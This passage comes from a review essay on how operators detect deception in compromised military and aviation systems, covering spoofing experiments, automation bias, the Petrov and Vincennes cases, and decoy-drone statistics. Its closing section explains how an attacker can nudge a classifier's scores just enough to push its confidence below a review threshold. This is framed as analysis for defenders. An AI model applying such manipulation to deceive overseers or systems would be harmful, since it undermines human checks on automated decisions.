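Suspicion could still do some harm because it takes up attention, and an officer who keeps looking for a better explanation may act too late. To test this, researchers would have to give only some officers a reason for suspicion, run all of them through the same missions, and score speed and quality separately. Gay and colleagues want alerts that help operators get through suspicion quickly and reach the best decision, but they don't recommend removing suspicion.

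#### An attack that hides on the display

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes plans for a harder test with drones. The pilot searches enemy territory for injured troops while malicious software secretly changes the drone's route. A second attack may falsify the pilot's display so that the drone still appears to be on course. That would remove the kind of clue that probably made the truck officers suspicious. The pilot would then depend on Sentinel, which runs on a separate computer and checks the control data for inconsistencies.

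Six of the twelve planned missions include an attack, and Sentinel misses three of those attacks. It also raises an alert in three of the six missions without an attack. An alert is therefore equally likely whether or not an attack is under way, although the pilot isn't supposed to know that at the start. The pilot can restore the original route, steer by hand, land the drone, call in a replacement or ignore the alert. Kim and colleagues report from earlier work that operators without special preparation don't respond in time or choose reliably among such options, even after the system has detected the attack.

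A later report on the project, SERC's *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes an experiment with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. After each mission, the pilots recorded their reasoning and their confidence in their decisions. The report argues that pilots should learn to keep an appropriate level of suspicion throughout a mission, even when no alert has sounded. This advice suggests that the truck experiment had not shown that suspicion itself makes operators perform worse.

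### False entries in a database

A truck that turns the wrong way gives its operator something to notice. A changed figure in a database may give none, because a false stock level or delivery date looks just like a true one. Biros, George and Zmud (2005), in *Inside the Fence*, report a field experiment in which professionals worked with a computer system that contained manipulated data. The researchers compared several ways of making them alert to the possibility:

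- Traditional classroom training had no effect on detection.
- Warnings that the data might be of poor quality raised detection.
- Warnings combined with just-in-time training, given shortly before people needed it, also raised detection, but led to more false alarms.

Even the best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

This experiment varied what people had heard before they started work, so it is better evidence than the correlation in the truck experiment that a reason for doubt can improve detection. People who found more of the false data also completed their tasks more accurately, though they spent longer on each problem. Distrusting everything was no substitute for finding the false entries, because people who raised more false alarms were less accurate.

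The 25% figure alone doesn't show how well people could tell true data from false. Suppose someone flags 25% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones. By the formula in the first section, her d′ is 0.97, which means she can tell them apart moderately well but is very reluctant to flag entries. If she flags 15% of the true entries instead, her d′ is only 0.36. Permission to flag more might help her in the first case, but in the second she needs better evidence. Because false alarms rose after the combined treatment, at least some of its effect could have come from a greater readiness to flag entries.

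It is unclear why the warnings worked when the classes didn't. Perhaps a class gives people general knowledge but no reason to apply it to the record in front of them, and a warning about the data they are using supplies that reason. Levine's truth-default theory would predict the same pattern, with the warning as the trigger. But the warnings mentioned poor quality, so people who heeded them may have looked for ordinary errors without considering that an enemy had tampered with the data. They could still catch a false entry this way, but they might not report an attack.

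Captain Elizabeth Autrey's *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection* (2001) tested whether training helps people detect deception in military simulations. Participants completed two command-and-control simulations, and some received training in between. The training drew on a theory of how speakers deceive listeners, for example by giving poor-quality information or leaving some out. The results were inconclusive. Autrey suggests that such training has to be specific to the computer system and the kind of work, which makes sense, since people need to know what a normal fuel figure looks like to notice an abnormal one. She also cites a 1998 study by Biros, her thesis adviser, in which users were trusting and easily deceived.

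### Checking the map against the camera

In GPS spoofing, an attacker sends false radio signals, stronger than the real ones, to a drone that relies on satellite navigation, so that it miscalculates its position. An attacker who adds only a small error at each step can push the drone gradually off course without setting off an automatic alarm. The map still shows the drone on its planned route because it draws the icon at the false position.

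The drone's camera still films the ground actually below it, even when its reported position is false. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used this in a simulation with 36 people, each supervising several drones. At random moments, the program prompted them to compare a drone's camera feed with the map and report whether the stated position was right. The table shows what they compared and how often they were wrong across 641 checks.

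| Feature compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The overall error rate, weighted by how often people used each feature, was about 17%, including both missed attacks and false alarms. Roads were probably the best guide because junctions and street grids have shapes that people can match, whereas stretches of field look much alike. But people chose what to compare, so they may have used roads mainly where the task was easy.

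Two other papers from the group report on the same method. *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) found that people detected more than 80% of attacks in 65% of sessions. However, 17% of participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged whether it was under attack. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) used a statistical model to infer people's strategies from the order of their actions. It found two main strategies, with no significant difference in correct detection. The information people could compare may have mattered more than their strategy.

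#### What the camera adds

The camera helps because the attack on the GPS signal doesn't change the video. If the attacker could also replace the video, the comparison would lose most of its value.

Suppose the operator reports a mismatch in 83% of checks on spoofed drones and in 17% of checks on the others. A mismatch is then 83/17, or about 4.9, times as likely under attack. If one drone in 50 is under attack, the odds after a mismatch are

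odds of spoofing = 1/49 × 4.9 = 0.10

After one mismatch the probability is only 9%, so an operator who abandoned the drone at once would usually be wrong. A second mismatch over different ground raises the probability to 33%, and a third raises it to 70%. These increases assume that the operator's errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if, for instance, she had misread the map's scale. An operator with good judgment would look again after the first mismatch, and would be quite unsure until she had.

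Elfar and colleagues' planning program chooses a drone's route and when to check on it, so that the places where the drone should be look different from the places where an attacker could have steered it. The researchers tested this by showing people a target location and two others, and asking which of the two they were less likely to confuse with the target. People with enough time tended to pick the location from the program's safer route. People under tight time limits had no such preference, and said afterwards that they hadn't had time to inspect both pictures.

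The program in the main experiment also showed people when to check and what question to answer. This removed the first obstacle, which is noticing a reason to check. The experiment therefore shows that people can use independent evidence fairly well when directed to it, but not that an operator busy with a mission would open the camera feed and think of spoofing.

### Pilots who blamed the instruments

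The nearest recent study of this problem comes from civil aviation. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had 30 student pilots fly a simulated Cessna in three scenarios, with no alarm and no help from air traffic control. In the first, false distances and headings steered the pilot towards the wrong airport in Fort Myers, Florida. In the second, they steered the pilot towards the wrong parallel runway in Tampa while the displayed speed rose. In the third, the displayed airspeed fell to zero soon after take-off.

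All the students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. They noticed a problem and looked for an explanation, but they weren't suspicious in Bobko and colleagues' sense because they didn't consider that someone might mean harm. More experienced students responded sooner (after 42 seconds on average, compared with 52 for beginners), were more likely to radio for help when unsure, and handled the scenarios better overall. But students who responded quickly didn't always diagnose the problem correctly, and students at every level knew little about spoofing.

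The students' first guess was more reasonable than it sounds, because aircraft measure airspeed from air pressure, not GPS. A failed instrument would make the airspeed reading fall to zero, but a real spoofing attack normally wouldn't. The second and third scenarios are therefore weak evidence that pilots would misread real spoofing, although the false headings in the first are a fairer test.

In the first scenario, a moving map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's true position, because the simulator couldn't falsify it. A student who compared the two screens could have seen the deviation. But across the three scenarios, students spent about 71% of their measured viewing time on the main flight display and a few related readings. Students who looked at these more tended to take slightly longer to detect a problem, though the correlation was weak (0.19).

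Durieux and colleagues also recorded signs that students looked for information that fitted their first explanation. These signs were about equally common at all levels of experience. One analyst judged from the students' behaviour whether the signs were present, and the researchers treat these judgments as exploratory. If the pattern is real, it could explain how a pilot can search for information and still not become suspicious, since a pilot who thinks an instrument has failed will check it for a fault.

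#### When the false data is an alarm

Attacks can also produce warnings about dangers that don't exist. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Safety vs. Security*, tested 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots in a simulator. One attack set off the pull-up alarm, which sounds when a plane is too close to the ground. Another caused collision warnings about aircraft that weren't there, and a third interfered with the system that guides landings.

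The attacks increased the pilots' workload and their distrust of the affected safety system, and in 38% of cases the pilots switched it off. They had good reason to doubt the warnings, and they acted on that doubt. But switching off a collision alarm, unlike doubting a single warning, also stops it from warning of real aircraft.

Smith and colleagues describe two earlier simulator studies of navigation attacks. In one, pilots monitored their instruments less well during an attack, and a warning helped, much as warnings helped the professionals Biros and colleagues studied. In the other, pilots noticed most of the attacks during the flight.

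### Controllers with little confidence

In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers how confident they were. The controllers watched simulated traffic in which some aircraft froze, changed heading without instructions, sent false altitudes or appeared twice. Attackers can imitate the radio signals that real aircraft use to broadcast their positions, so such false tracks could appear on a controller's screen.

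Controllers earned 100 points for a correct report within a minute and fewer for a later one. They lost 100 points for a wrong report or for making none within eight minutes. The researchers then adjusted the scores for how hard each kind of attack was to identify. The average score was −391 after a short briefing and −199 after a video about how the attacks look on the screen. Seven of the eight controllers improved, but none reached a positive score in either session. All of them saw the video before the second session, so practice may account for some or all of the improvement.

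The controllers rated their confidence that they had correctly identified malicious aircraft at 1.0 out of 4 after the first session and 1.9 after the second. The rise wasn't statistically significant, though with eight people only a large rise would have been. The ratings were low for people with an average of 18 years' experience, but they matched the controllers' poor scores. The police investigators studied by Kassin and colleagues, by contrast, were confident despite their poor results.

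One difference is that the controllers knew they were looking for attacks and were using an unfamiliar simulator, either of which could have made them cautious. They also gave only one rating for a whole session, which can't show whether they were less sure about the aircraft they got wrong.

The controllers' comments suggest how their usual work would differ from the simulation. One said it is hard to stay vigilant on the job because such attacks almost never happen. Another said the equipment at their normal workplace would let them tell a pilot's mistake from a real attack, which they could not do in the simulator.

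## How a machine's stated confidence changes the operator's doubt

A targeting screen may show an operator the word "launcher" with 94% beside it. She compares the label with her own view of the picture, then accepts, checks or overrides it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military AI, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a ranked target list with a confidence level for each entry. They warn that forged sensor data could make such a system misidentify targets. The operator might see only the score, with no sign of the forgery.

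Suppose the vehicle is a truck, and she rightly leans that way, giving "launcher" only 40%. If launchers and trucks are equally common, the score is well calibrated and the machine's evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply her odds by the machine's:

odds of a launcher = 40/60 × 94/6 = 10.4

That is a probability of 91%, so she has good reason to change her mind. But if an attack produced the score, the same reasoning leads her to abandon a correct answer she was unsure of and become confident in a wrong one.

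The operator can allow for possible tampering. Suppose the enemy can make the classifier label one vehicle in ten a launcher, whatever the vehicle is, and that the classifier is otherwise right 94% of the time. It will then label 94.6% of launchers and 15.4% of trucks as launchers. A "launcher" label now multiplies her odds by 6.1 instead of 15.7, which makes her 80% sure. A score of 99.5% would raise the multiplier only to 9.5, and even a score of 100% would raise it only to 10, leaving her 87% sure. That limit comes from the chance of tampering, which the score on the screen doesn't include.

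### Too much trust and too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, or an error of omission by failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The officers in the ground-vehicle experiment who did nothing when Sentinel gave no alert seem to have made errors of omission.

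People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine performs better. Overriding the machine is therefore not always the cautious choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

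### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested both problems with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The public data came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

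Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. In most of the ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for this task or as still being tested and trained. A program chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

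| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, reported rate | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Failed to follow correct AI advice, reported rate | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets responded to the description of the adviser's testing, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Neither factor made a significant difference to the young people in the public sample. Among all 9,000 adults in the earlier experiment, a well-tested adviser raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

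The switching rates are uncertain because the paper gives two sets, with no explanation for the difference. The text gives overall rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but the summary statistics give 14% and 23%. In both sets, the public changed their answers much more often.

#### What the percentages count

The 3.9% for cadets (20 of 516 trials) and 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592) understate how often people followed wrong advice. Those totals are close to the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong, and people could follow wrong advice in only about half of those rounds. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both rates are about twice the headline figures, though the cadets still did better.

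The 45% figure for "algorithm aversion" is harder to accept. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials contained correct advice, 229 failures to follow it would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The cadets had been right in 77% of their practice rounds, so this would have happened often. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people distrusted the algorithm.

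Practice scores also complicate the comparison between the groups. The public was right in only 52% of practice rounds, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, so some of what the paper counts as automation bias may have been a sensible response to low skill. A difference remained after the analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

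Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that the experiment can't prove it. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more common. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public.

Nobody in the experiment saw a numerical confidence score, and no enemy was trying to deceive anyone. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. That gap matters for experienced operators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

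### When the signs of reliability are false

Because the program chose at random whether each recommendation was right, the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. The cadets didn't know this, so it was reasonable for them to trust the well-tested adviser more. That trust led them to change their answers nearly twice as often for that adviser.

An enemy could exploit operators' good habit of trusting a classifier that has tested well. If it passed extensive tests on unaltered pictures, they may be right to trust it on such pictures. But its test record stays the same when someone starts doctoring its input pictures, so operators who pay attention to the record, or to a high confidence score, could be more vulnerable than those who ignore both.

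A good record may also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) describes the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because frequent failures keep people attentive. An enemy therefore has a reason to leave a system alone for months and attack on an important day.

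Wrong advice misleads people much more in some tasks than in others. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which researchers made an AI assistant misread some mammograms. On those scans, accuracy fell from around 80% to about 22% among inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists, and to 45% among very experienced ones.

Australian officer cadets, by contrast, seemed to ignore wrong labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them short videos from the position of a gunner protecting other soldiers. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot a person who came into view, sometimes carrying a weapon and sometimes a camera or phone. Some videos had labels like those an AI object detector would add, and some of the labels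 were wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels significantly affected the cadets' decisions.

The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could look for the weapon themselves. A radiologist looking for an early cancer has much fainter evidence to check the machine's answer against. The warning may also have made correct labels less helpful, since they didn't significantly reduce the cadets' mistakes either. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

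### Petrov and the missile warning

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to decide whether to report an attack. His screen rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", and his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reported a malfunction instead, and no missiles arrived. Investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches, according to TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017).

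Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov doubted the alert mainly because a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and radar showed nothing unusual. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said the strength of the alert had also made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure it could have passed them all under those circumstances.

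He doubted the alarm but wasn't certain it was false. He told both the BBC and TIME that he had put the odds at 50-50, far below the system's rating. His report of a malfunction was much more definite than his belief. The stakes help explain the difference, as he told TIME that he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war.

Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack. Passing the decision upward, normally a way to withhold judgment, might therefore have settled the matter. Referring a doubtful case protects people only if the next person examines it afresh.

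Luck played a large part. Petrov said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm. The false alarm also happened to show an implausibly small attack. If the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches, he would have lost his main reason for doubt. An enemy forging a warning could fake a larger, more convincing attack.

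### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack, but data from the ship's AEGIS combat system showed it climbing throughout, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

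An operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used, but left his equipment reading identification signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from a plane on the ground. He mistakenly attributed the code to the airliner and announced that it was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room challenged the identification.

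As the airliner came closer, another crew member repeatedly reported that it was losing altitude, although his own screen should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without looking at the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of those giving the reports. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, and the large screens he was watching couldn't show altitude in real time. He had learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire.

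Navy medical experts suggested that the crew member who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, gives another explanation. When the captain asked about the aircraft, he used a track number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. He was told that it was descending, which was true of the jet. On that account, the system's numbering helped cause the error, even though its radar data were correct.

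Kahn and colleagues call the case algorithm aversion, saying that AEGIS identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation doesn't support that description. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that AEGIS had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew failed to use the correct altitude data they had, which is different from rejecting an identification by the system.

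Correct data might not have prevented the attack. Crowe thought the altitude report alone was unlikely to have settled the decision, because the approaching aircraft could still have attacked from its true height. But General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report might have been pivotal.

David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner because it was climbing and giving off none of the electronic signals he would expect from an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that the *Vincennes* crew, with their more advanced radar, had a better picture.

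An operator's knowledge from outside the system can expose a false belief or strengthen it. Petrov doubted the alert because he knew what a nuclear attack should look like. The crew of the *Vincennes* knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and that intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, which made them more certain of their mistaken belief.

Two cases can show that such things happen, but not how often. Both became famous because they ended in disaster or nearly did, while few people hear about an operator who wrongly dismissed a minor alarm or accepted a correct one. Petrov would have had the same reasons if the missiles had been real, so the good outcome doesn't prove that his judgment was reliable. In neither case had an enemy planted false evidence in the system.

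### Showing operators the uncertainty

Better displays might help people doubt a machine at the right times. Crowe recommended that the *Vincennes*'s large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Pfaff wants military systems to make uncertainty visible to commanders. Such displays may change how much people trust a machine without helping them catch its errors.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments on trust with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Co-author Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came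 from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation.

More detail could help an operator find a mistake, but these results don't show that it did, because they measure how willing people were to approve a strike and not how well they told good recommendations from bad ones. A false recommendation can also come with plausible supporting detail, especially if the enemy has planted evidence in several of the system's sources. In that case, the extra detail could make operators more willing to approve a strike on a decoy.

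None of the military experiments here tested whether showing a confidence percentage helps operators catch a machine's errors, let alone errors that an enemy has caused. The blood-cell experiment in the first section came closer to testing displayed uncertainty. In that experiment, a classifier with less extreme confidence improved novices' calibration but not their skill. A classifier's lower stated confidence can therefore make people less confident without helping them see which answers are wrong.

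The effect of a machine's stated confidence on the operator's doubt should depend on whether that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong and an operator has time to check 20. If she picks them at random, she will find two errors on average. If the errors are all among the 20 least confident answers, a display that directs her to those answers will let her find all ten. But if an attack has made the errors the classifier's most confident answers, as attacks on vision-language models nearly did, the same display will lead her to none of them.

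She could instead check the ten least confident answers and ten more at random from the rest. Under attack, the random checks would find about one error on average. If that error had a score of 99%, it would also give her a reason to doubt the other high scores.

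## The costs of withholding judgment, and attacks that create doubt

An operator who doubts what she sees can pass the case to a colleague, but the colleague has to spend time on it, and a real launcher may drive away in the meantime. Chow's rule, which dates from a 1970 paper, gives the level of doubt at which passing a case on becomes worthwhile. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and passing the case on cost c. If the observer's confidence in the best answer is p, that answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

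expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of passing on = c

Passing on has a lower expected loss whenever p is below 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of this rule in which c can vary by case, which suits a battlefield, where delay matters more for some targets than for others.

With c at 0.1, the threshold is 90%. A classifier that is 98% sure a decoy is a launcher therefore doesn't pass it on for checking, while a person who is 60% sure of everything passes on every case, including the real launchers. If she is right 60% of the time, this is sensible, because answering herself would give an average loss of 0.4, compared with 0.1 for a check. If she is right 95% of the time but underconfident, answering would give an average loss of only 0.05, so checking every case doubles the loss.

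*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which they never are in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that exact probabilities aren't necessary, because the decision depends only on whether the confidence is above or below the threshold. With c at 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so confidences of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. Small calibration errors are therefore often harmless. But if an attack has raised the confidence on a decoy to 98%, the rule gives the wrong decision however carefully c was chosen.

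The value of c also depends on who receives the case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of a human review and the expert's own error rate when it works out the threshold. In the simplest version,

c = cost of the reviewer's time + reviewer's chance of being wrong

If her time costs 0.02 and she is wrong 8% of the time, c is 0.10. If the enemy's decoys fool her half the time, c rises to 0.52 for those cases. With only two possible answers, the likelier one has a probability of at least 50%, so once c reaches 0.5, passing a case on is no better than choosing the likelier answer. Sending a well-made decoy to a colleague who has the same picture and training achieves very little. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, accordingly evaluates the model and its human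 reviewers as one system.

### How the share of decoys changes what a suspicion is worth

An analyst might flag 80% of decoys and 20% of real targets as suspicious. If half of 1,000 objects are decoys, she flags 400 decoys and 100 real targets, so 80% of her flags are right. If only 5% are decoys, she flags 40 of the 50 decoys and 190 of the 950 real targets, so about 17% of her flags are right even though her skill is the same.

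A suspicion that is wrong five times out of six can still justify a check. When 5% of objects are decoys, an object starts with a 95% chance of being real, and her flag lowers that to 83%, which is below the 90% threshold. The table compares three policies, with c at 0.1 and a loss of 1 for each error. One policy is to accept everything, as a classifier does if it is 98% sure that each decoy is real. Another is to check everything, as the person who is always 60% sure does.

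| Share of decoys | Flags that are right | Cost per 1,000 objects: accept everything | Check only flagged objects | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 50 | 33 | 100 |
| 20% | 50% | 200 | 72 | 100 |
| 34% | 67% | 340 | 108 | 100 |
| 40% | 73% | 400 | 124 | 100 |
| 50% | 80% | 500 | 150 | 100 |
| 54% | 82% | 540 | 160 | 100 |

The overconfident classifier incurs a smaller loss than the person who doubts everything when fewer than 10% of objects are decoys. At 10%, which equals c, their losses are the same. When the share of decoys is between about 3% and 31%, checking only the objects the analyst flags gives the lowest loss. Above that range, she misses so many decoys that it is better to check the unflagged objects too. Her suspicions reduce losses the most when about 10% of objects are decoys, although they are right more often when decoys are more common.

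#### Decoys in Russian drone attacks

Russia mixes cheap decoys, mostly Gerbera and Parodiya drones, with the armed Shahed-type drones it sends against Ukraine. Yurii Ihnat, head of the Ukrainian Air Force's communications department, said in February 2025 that half were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) also gives 50%, but it links to a Ukrinform article, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, in which Ihnat puts decoys at 40%.

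Later counts support the lower figure. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that decoys made up 38% to 42% of launches in each of the last three months of 2025. For April 2026, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* gives 4,335 armed drones out of 6,583, which leaves 34% as decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* reported 30% to 40% in May 2026.

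The monthly averages hide large differences between attacks. Anokhin counts 300 armed drones among the 653 launched on the night of 5–6 December 2025, so 54% were decoys, while in some smaller attacks the share was as low as 20%. The mix of drones also changes quickly. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. By August, jet-powered drones made up around 56% of launches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026). If none of those were decoys, the decoy share that month was at most 44%. An operator who still assumed that half the drones were decoys, as in early 2025, would then have been too ready to dismiss a drone as harmless.

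In the table, checking everything is the better policy at most of these shares, if the defenders have time. The table may also overstate how well the analyst can tell decoys from armed drones, because both decoy models carry a Luneburg lens, which makes a small drone look like an armed Shahed on radar. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds* said it was hard to tell the two apart until someone had shot the drone down, especially at night. If she flags decoys and armed drones equally often, her flags don't help distinguish them. The published shares may be unreliable for the same reason, since someone had to sort the drones to produce them. According to Anokhin, some decoys carry small explosive charges, so even a correctly identified decoy can do damage.

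### Deception that aims at doubt

So far, the deceiver has wanted the observer to believe something false. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig, who studied military deception, also described a kind that works by making the enemy unsure. According to War on the Rocks' summary, misleading deception makes an enemy "very certain and very wrong", while ambiguity-increasing deception presents several possible courses of action, so that the enemy hesitates or delays.

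According to a US Army manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, commanders can hope that ambiguity will make the enemy delay a decision until it is too late, send forces to the wrong places, or do nothing. An observer who notices that something is wrong, becomes less confident and withholds judgment is well protected against misleading deception, but that response may be what the enemy wants when the deception is meant to increase ambiguity.

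An army can deceive the same enemy either by reinforcing a false belief or by creating doubt. If the enemy expects an attack in the north, false radio traffic can confirm that belief while the real attack goes south. If the enemy has no firm belief, equal signs of activity in the north and south may hold its reserves in the middle. In the second case, the defending commander could be perfectly calibrated, at 50% for each direction, and still have too few troops where the attack comes.

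#### A fake radio call near Pokrovsk

Maurin, who served on the Ukrainian side, describes a deception that used the enemy's checking to his side's advantage. On the night of 5 January 2025, he was in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Soldiers from his side were due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day, but the people in the command post didn't know whether Russian forces had already taken it. They knew that the Russians were listening to their radio. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

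Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner. They began to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent the soldiers holding the position to check it.

Checking a suspicious message against an independent source is usually good practice, and these soldiers had the best source available because they could look for themselves. But looking revealed their presence. In Chow's terms, c included the risk that a drone overhead would see them, which they may not have considered. A patrol that leaves cover or a crew that switches on its radar for a better look also risks revealing itself, while an analyst who compares a new picture with last week's does not.

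The call would have been less useful if nobody had come out, because the trench would have looked the same whether it was empty or soldiers had stayed in the bunker. Maurin writes that his side later used the method to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

Maurin's account describes a single incident in which he took part. The timing makes it likely that the call brought the soldiers out, but they could have been starting a patrol anyway. He also has a commercial interest, which he discloses, as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He is careful, however, to say that he saw people react to a fake call, and that he is proposing an effect on automated classifiers that he did not observe.

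He proposes that a decoy can be useful even if the enemy eventually rejects it, because an analyst or a program has to spend time on it first. He expects a new type of decoy to work best at the start, before the enemy has confirmed examples to train its classifiers on. He would judge whether a deception was worthwhile by whether the enemy used more resources than the deceiver and whether the deception gave the deceiver more freedom to act, neither of which requires the enemy to believe anything false.

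### Making a machine doubt

The earlier classifier gave an image scores of 4 for launcher, 1 for truck and 0 for bus, which made it 94% confident in "launcher". An attacker who wanted it to answer "truck" had to change the image until the truck score passed the launcher score. An attacker who only wants the system to pass the image to a person can stop much earlier. Changing the launcher and truck scores to 3.7 and 1.3 lowers the confidence to just under 90%, which is enough when c is 0.1. These changes are a fifth the size of those needed to make the two scores equal.

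A classifier with more extreme scores is harder to make uncertain. In Ullah and Khojasteh's network for sorting pictures into ten categories, the median gap between the top two scores was 14.4. An attacker would have to close about 85% of that gap to bring the network's confidence down to 90%, which would be almost as hard as changing its answer. Overconfidence therefore gives some protection against this attack, but it also leads to more confident mistakes. Even so, Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise a small Bayesian network's uncertainty than to lower it.

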